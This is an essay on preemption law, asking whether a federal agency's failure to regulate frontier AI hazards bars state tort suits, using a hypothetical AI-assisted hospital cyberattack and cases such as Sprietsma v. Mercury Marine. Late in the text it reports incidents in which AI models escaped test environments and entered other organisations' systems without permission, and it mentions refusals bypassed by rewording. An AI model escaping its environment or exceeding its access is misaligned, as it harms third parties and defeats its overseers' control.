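# Should a Federal Regulator's Inaction on Frontier AI Hazards Bar State Tort Claims Against Developers?

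## The question and the legal terms it turns on

Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States it is mostly state law, which state courts have built up case by case. Federal law can displace it, which lawyers call preemption. A defendant that establishes preemption defeats the claim, no matter how careless it was. Makers of pesticides, medical devices, drugs and cars have raised this defence for decades, usually by citing something a federal agency required or approved. A developer of advanced AI may have few such requirements or approvals to cite, and its defence would rest on an agency's inaction.

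Suppose a criminal group uses a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models, to break into a regional hospital system's network. The model finds a weak point, writes code to exploit it and spreads the attack between machines faster than the staff can respond. The hospitals lose their records and divert ambulances. A stroke patient is treated two hours late and never recovers her speech. She and other patients sue the developer in state court, alleging that it released the model knowing what it could do, with safeguards that a determined user could bypass. The developer answers that a federal agency with authority over AI knew of the hazard and chose not to act, and that a state jury may not second-guess that choice.

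The case is invented, but hospitals do suffer this kind of harm. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) reports that an attack in October 2026 forced staff at a Falls City hospital to work on paper and sent critical patients elsewhere. In August, Hughes's *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack* (2026) described a health system still working at limited capacity. AI may or may not have played a part in those two attacks, but it did in the ones described in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). That public notice, dated 5 December, describes AI-driven campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October, so it shows that one federal body knew of the hazard. But the FBI investigates crimes and does not write safety rules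 for AI developers. Its knowledge alone would not support the developer's defence, which requires an agency that could have regulated the developer.

Patients can sue the hospital too. *Anne Arundel patients sue Luminis Health after cyberattack exposes medical data* (Gellman and Boteler, 2026) reports such a suit in Maryland. The developer becomes an attractive defendant when the attackers are out of reach and the hospital took ordinary precautions.

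The developer's answer raises two questions: what the law is, and what it should be. A court would settle the first by reading federal statutes, agency records and Supreme Court precedents. The second is for Congress, which would decide whether a regulator's silence should shield developers or whether a statute should ensure that it never does. The answers can differ. Someone could think that the defence fails today because no federal law supports it, and also that Congress should create the bar because juries in fifty states make poor AI regulators.

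### What the patients would have to prove

The simplest claim is negligence. The patients must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would have, that the breach caused their injuries, and that the law compensates such injuries. Releasing the model after internal tests had shown that it could penetrate defended networks might be a breach. Duty and causation are harder to show, because the patients never dealt with the developer and a criminal's act came between the model's release and their injuries. Courts often treat a stranger's crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. The patients would argue that this exception applies.

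Product liability focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the plaintiff must generally prove that a commercially sold product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. In a design defect claim, the defect lies in the product's plan. The patients might point to refusals that fail when a user rewords a request, or to the lack of an identity check before a user reaches the model's strongest hacking abilities. Many states would also expect them to show a safer design that the developer could reasonably have adopted.

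A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell those at risk. The hospital case fits this claim awkwardly because the patients could have done nothing with a warning. The people who could have used one were the hospital's security staff and the firms whose software the model could break.

Courts have also not settled whether an AI model is a "product", so the patients could defeat the preemption defence and still lose. Many courts have confined product liability to tangible things and treated software as a service or as expression. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with a minor, a federal district court allowed claims about design features, such as missing age checks, and dismissed those based on what the chatbot expressed. It also let the plaintiff proceed against Google as the maker of a component,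 the underlying language model. That ruling is relevant to the patients because a criminal may reach a frontier model through someone else's application. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of August 2026, suits over health-related AI were generally at an early stage and had produced no findings on the merits.

### How a verdict comes to count as state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even where state law conflicts with it. A jury's award to one injured person can affect a manufacturer in much the same way as a state statute, because the award rests on a duty to have warned or designed differently, and the manufacturer must follow that duty to avoid another award.

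In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the federal pesticide statute displaced a state tort claim. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The statute forbids states from imposing labelling "requirements" that add to or differ from the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without such a warning. Both sides accepted that a tort duty is a state requirement.

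Whether a federal statute bars state tort claims depends a good deal on its exact words. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress, explain that "requirements" normally covers common-law duties, which are duties developed by judges. But when a boat safety statute displaced any state "law or regulation" that differed from federal rules, the Supreme Court read the phrase as covering only enacted rules and let an injury suit proceed.

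The same phrase appeared in a 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models. The Senate struck the clause by 99 votes to 1 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an undated paper against the proposal, read the clause as blocking civil suits by people whom AI systems had injured or defrauded. That reading was open to dispute, because the pairing of "law" with "regulation" was one of the Court's reasons for allowing the boat suit. The Court also relied on the word "a" before "law" and on a separate clause preserving liability.

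The wording reflects a disagreement about what tort suits are for. Wells, Marcantel and Winters (2011), in *Preemption of Tort Lawsuits*, found that the Supreme Court moves between treating a suit as regulation that deters bad conduct and treating it as compensation for a private wrong. In principle the choice should not matter, because Congress's intent is supposed to decide every preemption case. In practice, they argue, preemption clauses are vague enough that the regulatory view makes it easier to find a conflict. For example, an agency's reluctance to regulate looks like a contrary policy if the hospital suit is a way of regulating model safety, but it has much less to do with the suit if the suit is a stroke patient's claim for her lost speech.

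### The ways federal law displaces state law

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute contains a clause that identifies the state laws it displaces. For instance, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, so a state cannot cap airfares.

Without such a clause, a court may still infer that federal law displaces state law. Field preemption applies when federal rules are so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add anything, as with rules for locomotive equipment. Few lawyers would describe today's thin federal law on frontier models in those terms.

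Impossibility preemption applies when a party cannot obey both federal and state law, as when a federal rule prescribes the exact text of a label and a state duty demands different text. The Supreme Court does not require literal impossibility. Adkins and colleagues note that it has found compliance with both "impossible" even where the company could have asked the federal government for permission to do what the state wanted, or could have stopped selling the product. But an agency that has issued no rule has given the developer nothing to obey, so it is difficult to see what the state duty would conflict with.

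Obstacle preemption is the looser category and more promising for the developer. It applies when a company could obey both laws but the state law would frustrate a federal purpose. For example, if a federal rule deliberately lets carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, a state duty to install one particular kind removes that choice, even though any carmaker could comply with both. Wells and colleagues criticize the test for giving judges enormous discretion, since judges must first decide what the federal purpose was. Justice Clarence Thomas has rejected the Court's obstacle doctrine as inconsistent with the Constitution.

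The presumption against preemption weighs against all this. Courts assume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers, including those over health and safety, unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". If a federal food statute left it unclear whether a city inspector may close a dirty restaurant, a court applying the presumption would hold that she may. The Supreme Court has applied the presumption unevenly. It ignored it in several major cases, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption has no place in express preemption. Several federal appeals courts have since stopped applying it in express preemption cases, while the Third Circuit still applies it to subjects that states have historically regulated. The patients would have a stronger argument for the presumption in an implied preemption case, which the 2016 decision does not cover. The developer could still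 cite a 2000 decision that declined to apply the presumption to maritime commerce because of its long history of federal regulation, but frontier AI has no such history.

Congress can also protect state law directly, through a savings clause. The federal vehicle safety statute provides that meeting federal standards does not exempt anyone from common-law liability, so a carmaker can still be sued over the design of a car that meets every federal standard. Such clauses protect less than they appear to. In 2000 the Supreme Court relied on that provision in holding that the statute did not expressly displace a tort claim, but it then held that the claim was displaced by implication because it was an obstacle to a federal rule.

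A federal standard is a floor if states may exceed it, as they may with the federal minimum wage, and a ceiling if they may not. Federal meat inspection law works as a ceiling. The Supreme Court struck down California's extra rules for slaughterhouses in 2012, although the slaughterhouses could have followed both sets. Regulatory inaction fits neither term well. An agency that has made no rule on a hazard has set no floor. If its inaction also barred state suits, it would act as a ceiling without any federal standard, so developers would owe nothing specific under federal law and could owe nothing more under state law.

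Preemption takes a claim away from the jury altogether. A developer without that defense can still make a weaker argument to the jury. In many states, it may offer its compliance with government rules as evidence that its product was sound, and the jury decides how much weight to give that evidence.

### Frontier hazards and ordinary consumer harm

The most capable models pose the hazards at issue here: help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which a model acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would give these hazards a legal definition. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic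 risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The incident must also take one of three forms: the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

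The hospital attack might not qualify. If four patients die and the repairs cost $200 million, the incident falls below both thresholds, even though the model behaved as it would have in a larger attack. An agency whose mandate covered only catastrophic risk might have had no authority over the risk that harmed these patients, so the developer could hardly rely on the agency's inaction to bar the patients' claims.

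Ordinary consumer harm from AI usually falls on a user or customer. The suits that the Congressional Research Service surveyed concern chatbots that talked with minors about mental health, apps that shared intimate data, and insurers that allegedly used algorithms to deny care. These injuries come one at a time, and courts see enough similar cases to learn from them. By contrast, victims of a frontier hazard may never have used the model, and so had no chance to read a warning or accept terms of use. A single event could also cause more damage than the developer can pay for. Such events may be too rare to give juries or regulators much of a record to learn from, which affects how much to trust each.

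### Doing nothing, and deciding that nothing should be done

When a developer pleads that an agency "chose to do nothing", it conflates regulatory inaction with a decision not to regulate. It is regulatory inaction if the agency collected reports of AI-assisted intrusions for two years and held some meetings but never began work on a rule, perhaps because it was short of staff or the reports never reached anyone with authority. It is a decision not to regulate if the agency proposed to make developers restrict hacking abilities, took public comment, and then published a finding that mandatory restrictions would do more harm than good, because defenders need the same abilities and developers should stay free to choose their own safeguards. In both cases there is no federal rule, and the stroke patient has the same injury.

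The difference matters greatly for preemption because an idle agency has produced nothing for a state verdict to contradict. An agency that has published a reasoned finding has arguably made federal policy, and a verdict may contradict that policy if it penalises a developer for doing something the agency meant to leave developers free to do.

The Supreme Court drew a comparable line in *Durnell*. EPA does not judge whether a pesticide works when it registers one, so farmers' suits over claims of effectiveness had survived an earlier preemption challenge. EPA does judge whether the label needs a health warning, and on that question the federal answer prevailed. An AI developer would have a weaker case than Monsanto, because EPA's judgment was part of a label approval that Monsanto had a legal duty to follow, under a statute with an express preemption clause. A finding that no rule is needed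 requires nobody to do anything, and it is arguable whether it has the force of law, meaning the binding effect of an action that an agency takes through powers and procedures Congress gave it. Real agency records also tend to be less clear than either history. They may consist of a shelved proposal, a denied petition or an official's speech. Much of the developer's defence would depend on whether a judge read such a record as a decision or as delay.

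## What federal bodies can do about frontier AI and what they have left undone

No federal agency has general authority to write safety rules for frontier models, and no developer needs federal permission to release one. If the hospital patients sued in December 2026, the developer would have no federal safety rules to cite, only some voluntary tests, a hurried export order, an accord without penalties, and a presidential campaign against state AI laws.

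### The bodies that test models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing to a federal AI safety agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with developers. But it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a draft bill that would move CAISI out of NIST and let it make rules. Until Congress passes such a law, CAISI cannot require developers to submit a model, limit what the model may do or delay its release. If its staff discovered that a model could break into a hospital's network, they could do little more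 than warn the developer and other agencies.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and signals intelligence service, has a newer role. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with greater hacking abilities than any before it. According to Bullock, officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI then began to talk about requiring a licence before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than that.

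McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) reports that the order gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before a release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider leaving room in their schedules for up to 30 days of government access.

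A developer that declines to take part breaks no law. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes. Its only instruction about enforcement concerns users. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, as Latham & Watkins's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains. That might eventually send the hospital's attackers to prison, but it places no obligation on the company whose model they used.

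The programme could still affect the patients' case, but perhaps not in their favour. Their negligence claim depends on what the developer knew about the model's hacking ability, and the government's measure of that ability is classified, so they would probably have to rely on the developer's own test results.

### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary framework, his administration used its binding export control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad and treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export. A public service cannot easily check every user's nationality, so in practice, as Bullock writes, the order required Anthropic to withdraw the model from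 the public.

A security vulnerability had prompted the order, and observers disagreed about how serious it was. Bullock, who works on AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, leaves that question open. *Congress Should Do Something* criticizes how the government acted. The government seemed to have been caught unprepared, used authorities that were not designed for AI and may not have covered the case, and gave Anthropic no hearing. The line was back on the market by mid-November, when a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, was publicly available.

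So the federal government can stop a release when it is alarmed enough. But the order dealt with who could use Fable 5, not what safeguards a model must have, so it gave neither Anthropic nor its competitors a standard to meet. A developer sued over another model could say only that Commerce had this power and did not use it.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety-test results to the government every quarter. The proposal implemented an executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The department did not finish the rule.

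### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against developers under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. It can investigate a company, take it to court and obtain binding orders. A developer that advertised safeguards it did not have would be an obvious target. Releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards might also count as unfair, but the commission has made no rule to that effect. The patients cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, because only the commission can enforce it.

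Most of the Federal Trade Commission's work on AI has concerned ordinary consumer harm. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test chatbot companions for effects on children. In December 2025 it set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, a writing assistant it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews, partly because it found that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr decision records a federal agency's choice to pull back from regulating an AI company, but it concerns fake reviews, and it would be a stretch to infer the agency's view on hacking from it.

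### The White House accord

In late September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six firms (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the term Trump has told agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Developers of frontier models should monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should make sure that models do not hack into systems on their own. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems reported.

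On paper, the accord covers much of what the patients would accuse the developer of neglecting. But Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump compared the document to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

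A few days later Trump announced a different body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a member. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump did not specify its powers when he announced it, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes. Coordinating agencies does not give a task force the power to make rules, which Congress would have to grant.

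A signatory that skipped the outside audit would face no federal penalty. The accord might still help the patients, who could offer it to a jury as evidence of what the leading developers regard as reasonable care.

### The campaign against state AI laws

Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy but contains no safety standard. Most of its instructions concern state AI laws. The attorney general had to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. The FTC had to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models and when it might override state laws that require changes to a model's output. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules.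 Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* adds that agencies had to consider making some grants conditional on states either not passing AI laws or signing binding agreements about their existing ones.

The task force was created on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The Commerce list and the FTC statement were both due on 11 March, but neither agency had announced anything when Baker Donelson reviewed progress in *Emerging Federal AI Policy*, after the White House had sent Congress its own legislative framework that month. In that framework, its most explicit position on who should regulate AI, the administration asks Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. It also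 asks Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving states free to enforce their generally applicable laws against developers. Congress has not enacted these recommendations.

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. Under the Supremacy Clause, federal law means the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and rules that agencies make under power Congress has given them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI* concludes that the December order sets litigation priorities and preempts no state law directly. Baker Botts's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares the order with airline deregulation, which produced a single national standard because Congress passed a statute. The Justice Department's task force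 can rely only on the president's own constitutional powers and whatever arguments it can win in court.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners whom the authorities had not told of their right to consular help. Texas refused, and the Court held that the president's memorandum could not override the state's procedural rules, because neither a treaty nor Congress had given him that power. An executive order can displace state law where Congress has delegated the power to do so, but nobody has identified a statute that delegates it for state AI laws in general or for tort claims against AI developers.

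The first AI case in which the Justice Department intervened did not produce a ruling on preemption. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law requiring developers and users of AI decision tools to guard against discrimination in areas such as hiring and credit, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech. The department joined on xAI's side on 24 April, and its complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, who asked for a pause because the legislature might rewrite the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado has since replaced the law with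 SB 26-189, according to AlgeriaTech.

### State laws on frontier models

Three states have passed laws aimed at the most capable models: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

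All three use the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act and require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the details.

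| Law | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Highest civil penalty | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $3 million for a later violation | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | $3 million for a later violation | Required for large developers |

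None of the penalty money goes to an injured person. In California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. New York's attorney general also enforces that state's law, while its financial regulator writes the rules. The Illinois act appears to follow the same pattern. California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but its statute gives people harmed by a model no right to sue. The stroke patient would have to bring an ordinary tort claim and use the statute, if at all, as evidence.

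A developer's published framework might be good evidence. If it promised to withhold a model that could attack defended networks without help, and the developer released one anyway, the patients could show the jury the company's own promise. Not every framework would be that useful to them. Bullock points out that a developer can satisfy the California law with a document that meets the formal requirements but commits it to very little, and describes xAI's framework as bare-bones.

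The Illinois audits have a related weakness. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient, and thinks only the uncertain prospect of later tort liability would discourage developers from hiring auditors who will approve anything. If Bullock is right, the Illinois system depends partly on people being able to bring lawsuits like the patients'.

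### The suits so far

People have mostly sued AI developers over conversations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the company behind the chatbot he had been talking to. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. It did not rely on Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for content other people supply, although that would have been an obvious defence for an internet company. In May 2025 the federal trial judge let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as speech. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with the family, so no appeals court will review that ruling.

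OpenAI raised a wider set of defences in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and they sue for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that he had shown signs of suicidal thoughts before he used it and that it had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. OpenAI also argued that he had broken the terms of use, and it invoked Section 230.

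That last defence is a form of preemption, since Section 230 forbids state-law liability that is inconsistent with it. But the bar comes from an act of Congress, and the dispute is over whether a chatbot's own sentences count as someone else's content. Neither company relied on the argument that a federal agency could have regulated chatbots and had not. That argument would have been weak in a suit over a chatbot's conversations, and the companies had stronger ones.

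Neither case involves a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escaped its developer's control. The hospital patients would be asking a court to extend the law to bystanders who never used the product and to a hazard the chatbot cases do not address. The first frontier-hazard plaintiffs may well be businesses rather than patients. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. An organisation whose system a model entered would have an easier case than the stroke patient, because no criminal's act would come between the developer's conduct and the damage, and the developer would already have admitted what happened.

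## The argument that inaction leaves state claims standing

The hospital patients' lawyers would rely first on *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the boat suit in which the Supreme Court read "law or regulation" as not barring tort claims. The manufacturer also argued, much like the AI developer, that the suit was barred because the Coast Guard had studied the hazard and decided not to regulate it, but all nine justices rejected this defence.

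### The propeller case

On 10 July 1995, Jeanne Sprietsma was riding in a ski boat on a lake on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. The boat turned, she fell overboard, and the propeller struck and killed her. Her husband, Rex, sued the maker of the outboard motor, Mercury Marine, in an Illinois court, arguing that the motor was unreasonably dangerous because it had no propeller guard.

Federal law neither required nor prohibited propeller guards. The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 allows, but does not require, the government to set minimum safety standards for recreational boats, and the Coast Guard exercises that power. In 1988 the Coast Guard asked its advisory council of state officials, manufacturers and boating groups to study propeller guards. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, a subcommittee of the council found that propellers injured relatively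 few people, and that guards affected how boats handled at certain speeds and could create worse hazards. It also found that no single design would fit the hundreds of motors and thousands of hulls in use, and that fitting guards to the 10 to 15 million existing boats would cost too much. The subcommittee recommended that the Coast Guard "take no regulatory action", and the council agreed.

The Coast Guard also decided against requiring propeller guards. On 1 February 1990 Rear Admiral Robert Nelson wrote to the council's chairman that the accident data did not support a rule, given how "stringent" the regulatory process was. He doubted that any one guard would suit every boat and expected refitting millions of boats to be a major expense. He also promised to keep collecting data. Trial Lawyers for Public Justice's *Brief for Petitioner*, filed on Sprietsma's behalf, points out that the Coast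 Guard never published this letter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The states therefore had no notice that it might restrict their tort law, and no chance to object.

The Act's preemption clause bars any state "law or regulation" that sets a boat safety standard or equipment requirement "not identical to a regulation" of the Coast Guard. Under its savings clause, a company that obeys the Act and the Coast Guard's rules can still be liable "at common law or under State law".

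Sprietsma lost in all three Illinois courts. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that the savings clause ruled out express preemption but found the claim impliedly preempted. It reasoned that the Coast Guard had made an informed decision, which "equates to a ruling that no such regulation is appropriate", and that a damages award would in effect impose the requirement the Coast Guard had declined to impose. The AI developer would make much the same argument against a verdict for the stroke patient.

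### The government's position and the Court's ruling

The federal government took Sprietsma's side. It had taken the same position in 1997, under a different administration, in a similar propeller suit that settled before the Court could decide it. Solicitor General Theodore Olson argued that an agency may decline to regulate for reasons unrelated to whether victims should recover. It may find that it lacks the evidence its statute requires, or think that the states are better placed to act or that products vary too much for one rule. A damages award in a single case conflicts with none of those reasons. The prospect of liability may even encourage manufacturers to work on a problem that the agency could not solve.

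Olson also noticed that, oddly, the Illinois ruling would let a decision not to regulate displace more state law than a regulation would. Because of the savings clause, a boat maker that met a federal minimum standard could still face a suit. But under the Illinois court's reasoning, the boat maker would be completely protected if the Coast Guard studied a hazard and wrote no standard.

Olson also objected that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, and Nelson's letter was not one. The Coast Guard had not invited public comment on it, had not issued it at the end of a formal proceeding, and had sent it to one man. Olson left open how formal a decision would have to be to take priority, because he thought the reasons in this letter would not conflict with a verdict.

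Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the Court's opinion, and *Sprietsma Opinion & Federal Pre-emption of Ryan's Law* (Polson, 2019) reprints its main passages. Stevens thought it "quite wrong" to treat the Coast Guard's decision as the equivalent of a regulation forbidding states to require guards. The decision left the law on guards as it had been before the study. Citing a 1983 electricity case, he accepted that a federal decision not to regulate preempts state law when it amounts to a determination that nobody should regulate. But Nelson's letter showed only that the data had not met the Act's criteria for a federal rule. The Coast Guard had not rejected guards as unsafe or taken "the further step" of deciding that states should not require them either.

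Nelson doubted that one guard could suit every boat. A jury could share that doubt and still find that this boat, with this motor, should have had a guard. An AI agency might similarly decline to require identity checks for every model because no single design works for all of them. A jury could still find that one developer should have checked who was using its model's strongest hacking abilities.

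Stevens acknowledged that the Coast Guard's decision was "intentional and carefully considered", so a developer would have to show more than an agency's careful decision not to act. He also gave weight to the Coast Guard's own view that its decision preempted nothing. Mercury Marine argued that manufacturers need uniform rules, which was one of Congress's reasons for writing the preemption clause. Stevens replied that uniformity did not justify taking away remedies that compensate victims and promote safety, at least "absent a contrary decision by the Coast Guard". That qualification leaves room for agencies to preempt state claims. The Federalist Society's *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* treats the ruling as an implicit road map for regulators who want to keep such decisions away from juries.

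The justices sent the case back to Illinois, where Polson thinks the parties probably settled.

### The supporting decisions

An agency can displace state law only if Congress has given it the power to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court enforced that rule in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986). In 1980 and 1981 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) changed how telephone companies write off the cost of their equipment, which affects what customers pay. At first the FCC let state commissions keep their own methods when they set rates for service within a state. In 1983 it reversed itself and declared that its methods displaced theirs, partly because state methods could frustrate its policy of encouraging competition. The states won by five votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote, "An agency may not confer power upon itself." Congress had denied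 the FCC jurisdiction over in-state service, and the agency could not override that limit even for a good policy reason.

Preemption also requires a federal text, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.* (1988). Congress authorised controls on petroleum prices in 1973 and let the authority expire in September 1981. In 1986 Puerto Rico limited wholesalers' profit margins and forbade them to pass a new tax on to retailers. Oil companies sued, arguing that Congress had ended the controls because it wanted a free market, which Puerto Rico could not disturb. The Court rejected this argument without dissent. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that Congress might have wanted a free market, but wrote that "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws".

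Scalia also narrowed the 1983 statement that Stevens would later cite. He wrote that it could not mean that deliberate inaction always preempts state law. Inaction can preempt when it is joined with action, as when a comprehensive federal scheme intentionally leaves part of its field without controls. Once the price controls had expired, there was no such scheme.

When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* in April 1995, no federal stopping-distance standard for trucks was in force. The case arose from two accidents in Georgia in which tractor-trailers without antilock brakes jackknifed into oncoming traffic. One left Ben Myrick paralysed and brain-damaged, and the other killed Grace Lindsey. An earlier federal standard had been strict enough that manufacturers expected to need antilock brakes, but a federal appeals court suspended it because the regulator had not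 considered how often those brakes failed on the road. The regulator kept the text in its rulebook as a guide to what it still considered reasonable.

In Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick, the manufacturers argued that the absence of regulation was itself a form of regulation. Justice Thomas answered that they could obey state law because there was no federal standard to comply with. He added that a verdict against them would not undermine any federal objective for antilock brakes, because no such objective existed without a standard.

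The U.S. Supreme Court's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984) goes further, because in that case federal law did bar the states from regulating safety. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a federally licensed plutonium plant in Oklahoma, had plutonium contamination on her body on three successive days in November 1974, and a company team then found more in her apartment. Days later she died in an unrelated car crash. Her father sued the operator, Kerr-McGee, and a jury awarded $505,000 for her injuries and property and $10 million in punitive damages. There was evidence that the plant had complied with most federal rules. An appeals court struck out the punitive award because it ruled that the award amounted to state regulation of nuclear safety.

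The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Byron White conceded that a large award influences a nuclear operator's conduct much as a state regulation would. But Congress had given victims no federal remedy, and he found it hard to believe that it would remove the state remedy without saying so. Congress had also assumed that state tort law would apply when it set up an insurance scheme for nuclear accidents in 1957. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, found it incongruous that Congress had kept states out of nuclear safety regulation largely because they lacked the technical expertise, yet a jury could penalise an operator for safety procedures it thought inadequate. The same objection would apply to a jury judging an AI developer's safeguards.

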